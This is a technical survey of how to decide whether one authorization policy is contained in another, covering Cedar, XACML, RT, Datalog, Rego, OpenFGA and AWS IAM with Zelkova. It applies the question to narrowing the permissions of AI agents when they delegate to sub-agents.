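# Deciding Whether One Authorization Policy Is Contained in Another: Cedar, Related Languages and the Permissions of AI Agents

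## What policy containment is and why agent permissions raise it

An authorization policy is a set of rules that a computer system uses to decide who may do what. Policy A is contained in policy B if B allows every request that A allows. The question of containment is older than AI agents, and administrators of ordinary cloud accounts face it whenever they tidy up their rules. It comes up more often with agents because people and programs keep rewriting an agent's permissions, mostly to narrow them, and a rewritten rule can look narrower when it isn't.

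### Requests and rules

An authorization system decides whether a principal (a user or a program) may perform an action on a resource in a given context. A request specifies these four things. The context holds facts such as the time of day or the size of a payment. The rules that together allow or deny each request form a policy set, which is often just called a "policy" below.

Cedar, an open-source authorization language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that the system denies a request by default if no permit rule applies to it, and that a forbid rule that applies overrides every permit. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, combines these conventions into one definition, under which a policy set authorizes a request if and only if the request satisfies at least one permit rule and no forbid rule.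 The decision can also depend on the attributes and group memberships of users, agents and resources. Cedar looks these up in an entity store that the application provides, so the same request can get different answers under different stores.

An AI agent acts on the world through tool calls. The language model emits a structured message that names a function and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the function. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, defines a tool invocation as any model-mediated request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or otherwise act on information, so reads that look harmless need authorization as well as writes. A tool call maps easily onto an authorization request. When an agent calls a function named send_payment, the agent is the principal, send_payment is the action, the payee is the resource, and the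 amount is part of the context. The enforcement point is the component that receives the call and permits or blocks it. Some designs put more into the request, such as *AgentCap* (2026), which adds the session and the agent's declared intent. Its policies can also depend on where an argument came from, so they can allow a payment that the user asked for and reject a recipient that an attacker planted in a document.

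### Containment as a subset relation

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, write a request as a tuple of principal, action, resource and context, and identify the meaning of a policy with the set of requests it permits. Containment is then set inclusion:

$$A \text{ is contained in } B \iff \text{allowed}(A) \subseteq \text{allowed}(B)$$

Containment depends only on which requests the policies allow, not on how they are written. Two policies without a line in common may allow exactly the same requests, in which case each is contained in the other and they are equivalent. Two policies may also be incomparable, each allowing a request that the other denies.

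*Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025), a paper on a language for data-usage rules, takes its definition of policy comparison from database theory. One query is contained in another if, on every database, all of the first query's results are also results of the second. A comparison of Cedar policies likewise has to cover every pair of a request and an entity store, including stores that do not exist yet, because the entity store can change the answer to a request.

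Many authors say "subsumes" for this relation, but that word is used in both directions, an ambiguity that "contained in" avoids. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a working proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Niyikiza (2026) mostly writes that the narrower constraint subsumes the wider one, but in a few places writes the reverse.

A claim about every request is awkward for a program to check, since there may be infinitely many. The way round is to look for an exception. "Every request that A allows, B also allows" is false exactly when at least one request exists that A allows and B denies. Writing $x$ for a request together with its entity store, and $A(x)$ for "A allows $x$":

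$$A \text{ is contained in } B \iff \text{no } x \text{ satisfies } A(x) \land \neg B(x)$$

The question is now a search for a single counterexample, which is a concrete request, with its data, that the supposedly contained policy allows and the other policy denies. If no counterexample exists, the formula on the right is unsatisfiable and containment holds.

Almost all work on containment uses some form of this reduction. *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver* (Hughes and Bultan) translates each ordering between policies into a Boolean formula that is satisfiable if and only if the ordering fails. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) checks whether $A(x)$ implies $B(x)$ for every $x$, which is the same test because the implication fails only where $A(x)$ is true and $B(x)$ is false. *Synthesizing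 Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and counts the solutions of $A \land \neg B$ to measure how much one policy allows beyond another.

A counterexample is a request to which some permit rule and no forbid rule in A applies, while in B either no permit rule applies or some forbid rule does. If A is an edited version of B, then adding a forbid rule, deleting a permit rule, or adding a condition to a permit rule never produces a counterexample, whatever else the policy contains. Adding a condition to a forbid rule can, because the rule may then stop blocking some requests. Most real changes mix several such edits or replace a rule outright, so they require a search for a counterexample.

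### A payment agent and two proposed permissions

Suppose an agent may call send_payment when the payee is in the group "approved" and the amount is at most 1000. That is the parent policy. Its owner now wants a smaller permission for a helper that settles minor invoices, and considers two versions. The first child policy allows payments to payees in the group "suppliers" up to 200. The second child policy is the first with one more condition, that the payee is also in "approved". With $p$ for the payee and $m$ for the amount:

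$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Parent:}\quad & p \in \text{approved} \land m \le 1000 \\
\text{First child:}\quad & p \in \text{suppliers} \land m \le 200 \\
\text{Second child:}\quad & p \in \text{suppliers} \land m \le 200 \land p \in \text{approved}
\end{aligned}$$

The parent denies a payment if the payee is not approved or the amount is above 1000. So a counterexample for the first child must satisfy

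$$p \in \text{suppliers} \land m \le 200 \land (p \notin \text{approved} \lor m > 1000)$$

The amount cannot be both at most 200 and above 1000, so that half of the bracket can never be true. The other half is true for a payment of 150 to Harbor Paper, a payee that belongs only to the group "suppliers". The first child allows this payment and the parent denies it, so the first child is not contained in the parent, even though its limit is a fifth of the parent's.

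For the second child, the same formula also includes the condition $p \in \text{approved}$. It can now be true only if the payee is both approved and not approved, or the amount is both at most 200 and above 1000. Neither is possible for any payment and entity store, so the second child is contained in the parent.

A containment result holds only relative to the entity stores that the check considers. If the company currently approves all its suppliers, then under today's entity store the first child permits no payment that the parent does not. But neither policy guarantees this, so if a clerk adds an unapproved supplier, the helper can make a payment that its parent cannot, even though no rule has changed. If the company does guarantee that all suppliers are approved, the check can assume this and search only the entity stores where it is true. The first child then passes.

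### Two errors a check can make

A containment check can accept a permission that is wider than its parent's or refuse one that is narrower, and the payment example shows both errors. A check that compares only the limits accepts the first child, because 200 is less than 1000. If the check instead requires the parent's text to appear in the child's, it refuses the second child, because the words "at most 1000" do not appear in it.

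A check is sound if it answers "contained" only when containment holds, so it never misses a violation. It is complete if it answers "contained" whenever containment holds, so every violation it reports is real. Torlak describes these properties as the absence of false negatives and of false positives, respectively, where a positive is a reported violation. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a check that always answers "not contained" is sound and one that always answers "contained" is complete.

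The first error is worse for security because it gives an agent authority that the delegator did not have. It also occurs in practice. Backes and colleagues describe AWS customers who wrote checks that search the text of a policy for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that opens a resource to the public. They call these checks unsound because they leave out part of what the policy language means. The second error is inconvenient, and a developer whose correct narrowing is repeatedly rejected will be tempted to pass on the whole parent permission instead.

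The third term, decidable, describes the containment problem for a given policy language, not a particular check. The problem is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right answer, though possibly after a long time. Whether such a procedure exists depends on what people can write in the language.

### Why test requests cannot settle it, and why general programs defeat it

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* observes that most development teams test authorization by trying particular cases, such as "Can Alice view this document?" One failed test disproves containment, but passed tests prove nothing about the cases that weren't tried. If the owner of the payment agent tried the first child policy on last year's invoices, and every supplier paid last year happened to be approved, all the tests would pass.

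Adding more tests would still leave most requests unchecked. Cedar's integers have 64 bits, so the amount alone can take $2^{64}$ values. A machine testing a billion values per second would need nearly 600 years to try them all for one payee and one entity store. Payee identifiers are strings, which further multiplies the number of cases. Backes and colleagues report that people who tried to list every possible request to a policy soon found it intractable.

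Reasoning about a policy's text instead of running it helps only if the policy language is limited enough. Suppose policies could be arbitrary programs. For any program M, with its input built in, we could write a policy A that runs M for as many steps as the payment's memo line has characters. A allows the payment if M finishes within those steps and denies it otherwise, so A always gives an answer. If policy B denies everything, then A is contained in B exactly when M never finishes, because otherwise a long enough memo would make A allow a payment. A procedure that decided containment for all such policies could then decide whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

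No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program finishes. If one existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads another program's text and predicts whether that program finishes when run on its own text. D would then loop forever if the prediction was that the program finishes, and stop otherwise. When run on its own text, D would finish if and only if it did not finish, which is a contradiction. A containment check that always ends and is both sound and complete therefore needs a policy language that limits what people can express. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar around such limits.

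### What an SMT solver does

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver usually does the search for a counterexample. A SAT solver, which is simpler, takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas whose smallest parts are statements about numbers, strings, sets and similar data.

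In one common design, a SAT solver treats each small statement as a true-or-false variable and proposes a combination of values. A separate procedure, such as one for arithmetic, tests whether that combination is possible. If it is not, the solver adds a condition that excludes it and tries again.

The second child policy illustrates the loop. Its counterexample formula contains four small statements: the payee is a supplier, the payee is approved, the amount is at most 200, and the amount is at most 1000. The formula requires the first three to be true and at least one of "approved" and "at most 1000" to be false. Logic alone allows one combination, with the first three true and the last false. The arithmetic procedure rejects it because an amount of at most 200 is also at most 1000. No combinations remain, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. For the first child, "approved"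 need not be true. The solver can make it false without contradicting the arithmetic, and it returns values such as a payment of 150 to a supplier outside the approved group.

An unsatisfiable formula proves containment, and Torlak shows how to turn a solver's satisfying values into a concrete Cedar request and entity store that a developer can read. The *XACML-SMT Tool*, an analyser for an older policy language, likewise returns either satisfying values or a proof. A solver may run out of time or report "unknown" for some kinds of formula, and a sound check must then refuse the permission.

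### When the question arises for agents

The oldest reason to compare two policies is to check an edit. AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing application in which one rule let users view and comment on photos they owned and on public PNG or JPEG files. A developer splits it into three rules: owners may view and comment on their photos, anyone may view and comment on image files, and nobody may do either with private files. The comparison tool reported that the new rules were less permissive, though they look equivalent, because the forbid rule also shut owners out of their own private photos. The developer could fix this by moving the privacy condition into the rule about image files, and the tool then proved the two versions equivalent. This mistake narrowed access, but for an agent the dangerous mistake is one that widens it, which can be caught by checking whether the edited policy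 is contained in the old one.

When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the question of containment arises at run time. Deriving a permission equal to or narrower than the one held, usually to pass it on, is called attenuation. Niyikiza gives the example of travel booking. Under today's common arrangements, the token an agent uses to check flight availability also authorizes it to complete a purchase and charge a corporate card. A prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in the agent's input to redirect it), a model's mistake or a compromised sub-agent can then lead to the use of authority that the task never required. To prevent this, he requires that a child token authorize only requests that its parent also authorizes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is stricter and says a sub-delegating agent should pass on only the resources that the sub-task needs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent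 Systems* (2026) lists narrowing permissions at each step among its preventive controls. Containment suits such chains because it is transitive. If every permission is contained in the one before it, the last is contained in the first, however long the chain is. If one permission is not contained in the one before it, that permission and those after it can exceed the original grant.

Comparing two permissions is harder, and several proposals leave open how to do it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) compares grants part by part: purpose, data labels, operations, permitted destinations and the number of further delegations. If an orchestrating agent may send output to the user and to internal systems, DelegateGuard refuses a child grant that adds an external web address. This works well when a permission consists of a few lists, but it does not cover conditions that relate one group to another, like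 those in the payment example. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) calls the subset relation semantic and requires each profile of the architecture to define how to compare scopes. It gives "read customer case 123" as narrower than "read all support records", but this example has the same gap as the first child policy, since the permission is narrower only if case 123 is a support record. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that a general ordering of scopes remains specific to each domain.

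The third occasion is newer and arises when developers ask language models to draft policies. *RAISE* (2026) tests prompts that contain a Cedar schema (the declaration of entity types, attributes and actions), a requirement in plain English and an instruction to return only the finished rules. Vatsa and colleagues warn that such a draft can compile and look correct while granting access that no one approved. Checking containment helps only if there is a trustworthy policy to compare the draft with, so they build reference policies from small pieces that a person or another model approves one by one. The draft must be contained in a "ceiling", which limits what it may allow, and must contain a "floor", which specifies requests it must allow. The floor is necessary because a policy that denies every request is contained in every ceiling.

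## Earlier languages: XACML, trust management, Datalog and Rego

Researchers compared access-control policies long before Cedar existed, and their results show which language features make containment easy, hard or impossible to decide. Comparing policies over fixed lists of attribute values usually takes little computation. Chains of delegation require more, but containment remains decidable. Unrestricted recursion makes containment undecidable, as does negation over data of unlimited size.

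### Decision diagrams for XACML

XACML is a standard XML-based language that describes a request by attributes of the subject, the action and the resource, such as "role = Faculty". Each rule returns permit, deny or "not applicable", and the policy specifies how to resolve conflicts, for example that any deny overrides a permit. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool that turns an XACML policy into a decision diagram.

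Margrave treats every attribute-value pair in the policy as a true-or-false variable and fixes an order for the variables. The diagram is a graph of tests on these variables. A request starts at the top and follows one branch at each test until it reaches an end point labelled with a decision. A full tree over 50 variables would have $2^{50}$ end points. The diagram is usually far smaller because Margrave stores identical parts only once and drops any test whose two branches lead to the same place. For a given variable order, two policies that decide every request alike have identical diagrams.

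Margrave compares two versions of a policy by walking through both diagrams together and labeling each end point of the combined diagram with the old and new decisions, such as "not applicable before, permit now". Fisler and colleagues call this change-impact analysis, and it returns every combination of attribute values whose decision changed, along with both decisions. If the application denies requests to which no rule applies, the new policy is contained in the old one exactly when no end point pairs an old refusal with a new permit.

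The running example is a university's grading policy. A careless edit gives teaching assistants the same rights as faculty, and the comparison lists eight newly permitted combinations. Four of them involve external grades, which only faculty should assign. An administrator can spot the mistake in this list without having written a rule about external grades.

Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on Continue, a conference manager that several conferences had used. Its policy needed 50 variables and produced a diagram of 1,268 nodes, or 817 once they excluded impossible combinations of attributes. Building the diagram took about two seconds. Each of twelve property checks was too fast for a millisecond clock to measure, and comparing two versions of the policy took 2 milliseconds. These times are good for 2005 hardware, but they come from one application, and in the worst case a diagram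 grows exponentially with the number of variables. A security employee at a large financial institution told the researchers that its policies had at most about 100 attribute-value pairs, but a published case study of a bank seemed to need at least 432.

Margrave's speed depends on ignoring XACML's different data types, complex conditions, requests with several subjects and hierarchical resources. It also has no arithmetic, so it could only treat "amount at most 200" and "amount at most 1000" as two unrelated variables. It would then reject the second child policy from the payment example, giving a false counterexample in which the amount is at most 200 but not at most 1000. The user can rule out that case by adding a constraint, but has to think of every constraint of this kind.

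A constraint used in the analysis must also hold in the application. XACML allows the action attribute to hold several values, and Margrave found a counterexample in which a student asks to receive a grade and assign one in the same request. Assuming one action per request removes the counterexample from the analysis, but the problem remains in the running system unless the application sends only one action per request.

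A later version of the tool switched to first-order logic, which can describe individuals and relations as well as fixed attribute values. The slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* state its principle as "value expressiveness over speed", and the thesis *Margrave* presents queries over several policies that return all matching scenarios.

Other researchers translated XACML for SAT solvers. A SAT formula has a fixed number of true-or-false variables, so it can only represent unlimited data with a finite approximation. Fisler and colleagues tried Alloy, a modelling tool that uses SAT solvers. Alloy users must limit the size of each set, so a check that finds no counterexample within those limits can miss one that needs larger sets. Their first-order encoding also ran out of memory when given less than a third of the Continue policy. Hughes and Bultan's SAT translation covers a different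 subset of XACML from Margrave's, and Cutler and colleagues judge it neither sound nor complete.

The XACML-SMT Tool uses an SMT solver, which handles numbers directly. Vatsa and colleagues place Cedar's analysis and Zelkova, AWS's analyser for its cloud policies, in the same line of work.

XACML's third answer also complicates the definition of containment. In *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*, Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi count policy A as contained in policy B only if B permits everything A permits and A denies everything B denies. The second condition matters when the application decides how to handle requests that the policy neither permits nor denies. Cedar denies every request without an applicable permit, so the second condition follows from the first.

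### Containment when other people can change the policy

In trust management, several parties each write part of the policy and delegate decisions to one another. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, studied containment for a family of such languages called RT. A role $A.r$ is a set of principals that A controls, and a permission is simply a role. RT has four kinds of statement:

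$$\begin{aligned}
A.r &\leftarrow D && \text{D is a member of } A.r\\
A.r &\leftarrow B.r_1 && \text{every member of } B.r_1 \text{ is a member}\\
A.r &\leftarrow B_1.r_1 \cap B_2.r_2 && \text{everyone in both roles is a member}\\
A.r &\leftarrow A.r_1.r_2 && \text{for each Y in } A.r_1\text{, every member of } Y.r_2 \text{ is a member}
\end{aligned}$$

The last kind, called linking, lets A delegate to people it cannot name in advance. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a company where managers have access to a resource and can pass that access on, but only to employees. SA is the system administrator and HR the personnel department:

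$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SA.access} &\leftarrow \text{SA.manager}\\
\text{SA.access} &\leftarrow \text{SA.delegatedAccess} \cap \text{HR.employee}\\
\text{SA.delegatedAccess} &\leftarrow \text{SA.manager.access}
\end{aligned}$$

Under further statements, HR's managers and programmers are employees, and HR's managers are also SA's managers. These definitions are fixed, but HR can hire, and each manager can delegate to anyone. One question is whether Eve could ever get access. She could, if HR hired her as a manager. A more useful question is whether everyone with access will always be an employee. They will, because both routes into SA.access admit only employees, so delegating to an outsider gives that person no access.

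The second question is whether one role contains another as the policy changes. Comparing two Cedar policies, by contrast, keeps the rules fixed and varies the entity store. RT has no separate store, since a hiring record and a general rule are both statements. Li and colleagues therefore restrict which roles may gain statements and which may lose them. One role contains another if it includes all the other's members in every state the policy can reach under those restrictions.

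Comparing fixed policies is a special case. For the payees in the payment example, write

$$\text{Firm.child} \leftarrow \text{Firm.suppliers}, \qquad \text{Firm.parent} \leftarrow \text{Firm.approved}$$

and freeze these two definitions while the lists of suppliers and approved payees change freely. The child is not contained in the parent, because someone can add Harbor Paper to the suppliers alone. If the child is instead defined as $\text{Firm.suppliers} \cap \text{Firm.approved}$, it is contained. RT cannot express the limits on the amount.

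Containment is harder to decide than the question about Eve. Adding statements in RT never removes a member from a role, so it is enough to ask whether Eve has access when every role has grown as far as it can. Li and colleagues answer this in time proportional to at most the cube of the policy's size. Containment can fail because the smaller role gains a member or because the larger role loses one, so no single extreme state settles it. The cost depends on which statements the language allows:

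| Statements allowed | Complexity of containment |
|---|---|
| Members and inclusion | in P |
| Members, inclusion and intersection | coNP-complete |
| Members, inclusion and linking | PSPACE-complete |
| All four kinds | in coNEXP and PSPACE-hard |

A problem in P can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the input. With intersection, roles can encode any formula built from "and" and "or", because several statements about one role work as alternatives. A counterexample is then quick to verify but, as far as anyone knows, may take exponential time to find. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, although it may take exponential time. With all four kinds of statement, Li and colleagues show that if a counterexample exists, there is one of at most exponential size. The problem is therefore decidable, but they left its exact complexity open.

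The method for linking treats statements as rules for rewriting strings. The statement $A.r \leftarrow A.r_1.r_2$ turns "$A\ r$" into "$A\ r_1\ r_2$". The strings a role can be rewritten into are the routes by which a newcomer could become a member. If nobody can remove statements, one role contains another exactly when it has all of the other's routes. There may be infinitely many routes, but each rewriting step changes only the front of a string, so a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string symbol by symbol) can recognise them all. Checking containment between roles therefore reduces to checking containment between two automata, which is decidable. If some statements can be removed, the algorithm repeats this test for each set of statements that could remain.

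These are worst-case results. In practice, Li and colleagues suggest running two checks, one sound but incomplete and the other complete but unsound. The result is correct if the sound check returns "contained" or the complete check returns "not contained". Otherwise, the question remains undecided. For role-based access control, a more common setting in which administrators assign users to roles, Jha, Li and colleagues found that similar analysis problems are PSPACE-complete in general but solvable in polynomial time in two restricted cases.

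### The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman result

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked in 1976 whether a right could ever leak, which looks like an easier question than containment. Their model is a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object and a set of rights in each cell. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the matrix by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell where it should not be.

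No procedure can answer this for every set of commands. The matrix can store the memory of a computer, with one subject for each memory cell, and each command can carry out one step of a program. If the last step grants the right in question, the right leaks if and only if the program finishes. The problem becomes decidable if every command performs only one elementary operation. It can then be solved in polynomial time for a fixed set of commands, but is NP-complete when the commands are part of the input.

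This result concerns what a changing system can reach, so it does not make comparing two fixed policies undecidable. It is also consistent with the results for RT, whose policies change too. Li and colleagues explain that changes in RT have a few fixed forms, whereas the commands in the older model are arbitrary programs. An agent framework in which code grants and revokes rights depending on which rights already exist is closer to the older model.

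Dougherty and colleagues study a case between these two, in which the policy's rules stay fixed but the application changes the facts they depend on. They compare two sets of rules for reading review scores at a conference. The first lets reviewers review papers assigned to them and later read the scores of papers they have reviewed. The second lets them review any paper with which they have no conflict of interest, and later read its scores if they have reviewed it and still have no conflict. If the software assigns papers only to reviewers without conflicts, and conflicts never change, the first set is contained in the second. Containment fails if the chair can discover a conflict after the review is submitted, because the first set still lets the reviewer read the scores and the second does not. Dougherty and colleagues therefore check containment only in states that the application can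 reach under the policy, and their analyses are decidable when the model of the application is finite.

### What recursion does in Datalog

Datalog is a rule language from database research, and many authorization languages build on it. In the rules below, the arrow means "if" and a comma means "and". Policy A lets an agent read documents exactly two levels below a folder it owns:

$$\text{permit}(x,d) \leftarrow \text{owns}(x,f),\ \text{in}(g,f),\ \text{in}(d,g)$$

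Policy B lets it read documents at any depth:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{permit}(x,d) &\leftarrow \text{owns}(x,f),\ \text{under}(d,f)\\
\text{under}(d,f) &\leftarrow \text{in}(d,f)\\
\text{under}(d,f) &\leftarrow \text{in}(d,g),\ \text{under}(g,f)
\end{aligned}$$

The last rule is recursive because it uses "under" to define "under".

One can test whether A is contained in B by running B on just enough data for A to permit a request. Here, the data is three facts: an agent owns folder F, folder G is in F, and document D is in G. From these, B derives that G is under F, then that D is under F, and permits the request. Any other data on which A permits a request contains the same pattern, and further facts cannot withdraw a permission because the rules have no negation, so this one run proves containment for all data. The same test works whenever A has no recursion and neither policy uses negation,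 because A then has finitely many patterns to try.

Checking the opposite direction, whether B is contained in A, is harder because B permits requests matching any of infinitely many patterns, one for each depth. Here the first pattern is already a counterexample, because A does not permit reading a document that lies directly in the folder. But if containment holds, checking the patterns one by one never ends. Chaudhuri and Vardi proved in 1992, with a harder argument, that the problem is still decidable when only the supposedly smaller policy is recursive. When both policies are recursive, no general method can decide containment.

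The reason is that recursive rules can describe nested structure. Suppose agents on the same level of an organisation may share files:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{peer}(x,y) &\leftarrow \text{reports}(x,u),\ \text{manages}(u,y)\\
\text{peer}(x,y) &\leftarrow \text{reports}(x,u),\ \text{peer}(u,v),\ \text{manages}(v,y)
\end{aligned}$$

Two agents are peers if a path leads from one to the other by going some number of steps up the hierarchy and then the same number down. With r for a step up and m for a step down, these paths are written rm, rrmm, rrrmmm and so on. These words form a context-free language, as nested brackets do, and every context-free grammar can be written as a set of Datalog rules like these. If the first policy's grammar produces a word that the second's does not, a database consisting of a single path labelled with that word is a counterexample to the first policy being contained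 in the second. If there is no such word, containment holds.

An algorithm that decided containment for recursive Datalog would therefore also decide it for context-free grammars, and no algorithm can. For any program M, there is a grammar that produces every text except a correct record of a finished run of M. This grammar produces all texts exactly when M never finishes, so deciding containment would also decide whether M finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. Cutler and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Shmueli that equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable. Containment must then be undecidable too, because two programs are equivalent when each contains the other.

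RT's statements also translate into Datalog and can be recursive, so recursion alone does not make containment undecidable. Each RT statement defines a role of one named principal, while the peer rules apply to everyone and can recurse in the middle of a path. RT with linking can rewrite only the front of a string, so a finite automaton can describe its routes. Anyone comparing rules in Biscuit, a token format that uses Datalog, has to check which kinds of recursion they contain.

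### Rego and OpenFGA

Rego is the Datalog-based language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source authorization system. Cutler and colleagues argue from Shmueli's result that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to produce. Their conclusion is right for the full language, but they mistakenly describe Rego as having recursive rules. OPA's compiler rejects any rule that depends on itself, and their own Rego version of a to-do-list application computes group membership with a built-in graph function instead of recursion.

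Negation can make containment undecidable even without recursion. For any program M, a Rego policy can treat its input data as the record of a run of M and permit the request if the record reaches the end of the program and contains no wrong step. Checking that no step is wrong requires negation over data of any length, but no recursion. The policy permits some request exactly when M halts, so deciding whether it is contained in a policy that denies everything would decide whether M halts, which is undecidable for arbitrary programs.

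This does not rule out a check on a subset of Rego, or one that sometimes returns "unknown". Many real policies only compare a few attributes with fixed lists, and even a decision diagram can handle those. A tool would also need a way to identify the rule that gives the decision, because Rego has no built-in "allow" or "deny".

OpenFGA follows the design of Zanzibar, Google's permission system, and derives permissions from stored relationships between users and objects. In one of its sample models, a user can read a document if they are its viewer, its owner, or a viewer of the folder that contains it. Cutler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Zanzibar had no deep policy analysis, but an SMT theory of relations might make it possible.

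The automata used for RT offer another way to check containment for part of OpenFGA. The rule about folders follows one stored relationship, from the document to its folder, and then checks one relation on that folder. When rules like this are joined only by "or", they describe paths that a finite automaton can recognise. Containment between two such permissions should therefore be decidable over all possible relationship data. The argument does not extend to models that subtract one relation from another, which is how this family of systems expresses a forbid rule.

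### Whether Cedar was the first

Cutler and colleagues claim that no authorization language before Cedar had an SMT encoding that is sound, complete and decidable. None of the earlier systems described here is a counterexample, but the claim covers only SMT encodings. In 2005, Li and colleagues gave exact containment checks for RT that always terminate, using logic programs for the basic language and automata for the one with linking. Cutler and colleagues list that work among Datalog-based systems without discussing its containment results. They acknowledge that their comparison of languages is partly subjective and that they did not always have complete information.

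Margrave's diagrams are also exact if true-or-false variables capture everything the policy depends on, but they cover only a subset of XACML. Cedar goes further by giving exact answers for a whole language that has integers, strings, sets, group hierarchies and forbid rules. The RT languages that Li and colleagues analysed have statements that can only add members. They also have no numbers, so they cannot express even the parent policy in the payment example, which has a limit of 1000.

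## AWS IAM and the Zelkova analyser

AWS was using a tool called Zelkova to run SMT-based containment checks on customers' AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM) policies by 2018, several years before Cutler and colleagues published Cedar. IAM controls who may use resources in the AWS cloud.

### The IAM policy language

An IAM policy is a JSON document with a list of statements. Each statement has an effect, either allow or deny, and names the principals, actions and resources it covers. The statements combine like Cedar's permit and forbid rules, and their order doesn't matter.

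Action and resource names can contain the wildcards `*`, which matches any number of characters, and `?`, which matches exactly one. A statement can also have conditions, which compare facts about the request with fixed values. StringEquals requires an exact match, StringLike accepts wildcards, and IpAddress accepts a range of network addresses. Conditions can compare numbers but cannot do arithmetic. Torlak calls the language much simpler than Cedar because it has no nested expressions, entity store, group hierarchies or user-defined types. Without an entity store, IAM cannot look up whether a payee is approved, so the parent policy in the payment example has no direct counterpart in IAM.

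Conditions can still mislead a reader, especially when the request lacks the value they test. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message on the condition that it comes from a source called "mytopic", so someone scanning the text would see a restriction in both. One uses the operator ArnEquals, which fails if the request names no source. The other uses ForAllValues:ArnEquals, which succeeds in that case, so anyone can write to the queue by leaving the source out.

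### One comparison, from text to formula

Backes and colleagues illustrate the translation with two policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants ("tas") read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read every file under `cs240/`, except that students may not read the answers. With $p$, $a$ and $r$ for the principal, action and resource, the four statements become:

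$$\begin{aligned}
X_0:\quad & a=\text{getObject} \land p=\text{students} \land r=\text{cs240/Exam.pdf}\\
X_1:\quad & a=\text{getObject} \land p=\text{tas}\\
& \land\ (r=\text{cs240/Exam.pdf} \lor r=\text{cs240/Answer.pdf})\\
Y_0:\quad & a=\text{getObject} \land r \text{ begins with cs240/}\\
Y_1:\quad & a=\text{getObject} \land p=\text{students} \land r=\text{cs240/Answer.pdf}
\end{aligned}$$

X allows a request if $X_0 \lor X_1$ is true. Y allows it if $Y_0 \land \lnot Y_1$ is true, because $Y_1$ is a deny statement. A counterexample to "X is contained in Y" must therefore satisfy

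$$(X_0 \lor X_1) \land (\lnot Y_0 \lor Y_1)$$

Every request that X allows reads a file under `cs240/`, so $Y_0$ is true for all of them. $Y_1$ is true only when a student reads the answers, which X never allows. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and X is contained in Y. The reverse search immediately finds a request that Y allows and X does not, such as an outsider reading ClassRoster.pdf. Y's author considered students and answers but made the whole folder public.

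The pattern `cs240/*` needed only a check of how a string begins. Zelkova handles patterns with up to two `*` wildcards by checking how a string begins, how it ends and what it contains. It also has to exclude strings in which these parts overlap. For example, "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it doesn't match `ab*bc`, which needs two separate b's.

If Y covered all courses with the pattern `cs???/*`, X would still be contained in Y, since "cs240/" matches that pattern, but these tests would no longer be enough and Zelkova would use a regular expression instead. It also uses one for patterns with three or more `*` wildcards, because testing that a string contains b and contains c does not establish that b comes first.

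Now suppose that X also requires an address in the range 11.22.33.0/24, and that Y's allow statement requires one in 11.22.0.0/16. The number after the slash is how many of the address's 32 bits count. Zelkova represents the address as a bit vector (a fixed-length row of zeros and ones), sets the bits that don't count to zero and compares the rest. In hexadecimal:

$$\begin{aligned}
X:\quad & (ip \mathbin{\&} \text{FFFFFF00}) = \text{0B162100}\\
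Y:\quad & (ip \mathbin{\&} \text{FFFF0000}) = \text{0B160000}
\end{aligned}$$

Any address that passes X's test also passes Y's, so X is still contained in Y. If the two ranges were swapped, a student's request to read the exam from 11.22.44.1 would be a counterexample.

D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* that Zelkova also treats a policy as public if it admits more than a threshold number of IP addresses. This check goes beyond containment because it requires counting the addresses. Counting solutions is not a core feature of SMT solvers, so the researchers had to devise special encodings for it.

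### Why wildcard patterns are hard to compare

Comparing patterns one pair at a time can miss containment. The pattern `logs*` is not contained in `logs` or in `logs?*`, which requires at least one character after `logs`. But a policy that lists both covers everything `logs*` covers. Deny statements make the comparison harder because they remove patterns from the allowed set.

General-purpose solvers can fail on cases that look easy. Backes and colleagues report that neither of their two solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because the first wildcard in the second pattern can match the extra b. The researchers therefore extended Z3 with a tool that turns patterns into finite automata, combines them and looks for a string that the result accepts. In principle, this method always gives an answer. The extension was the fastest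 solver on only 525 of a million sampled satisfiable queries, often ones that the others never finished, and on none of a million unsatisfiable queries.

Backes and colleagues state, without proof, that the wildcards make Zelkova's decision problem PSPACE-complete. As with linking in RT, this means that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and that every other problem that can be solved within such a limit can be translated into it efficiently.

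A procedure can search for a string that matches one pattern and avoids a list of others by building the string one character at a time. It needs to store only the points in each pattern that the string could have reached so far. This takes little memory, but the number of combinations to try can be exponential.

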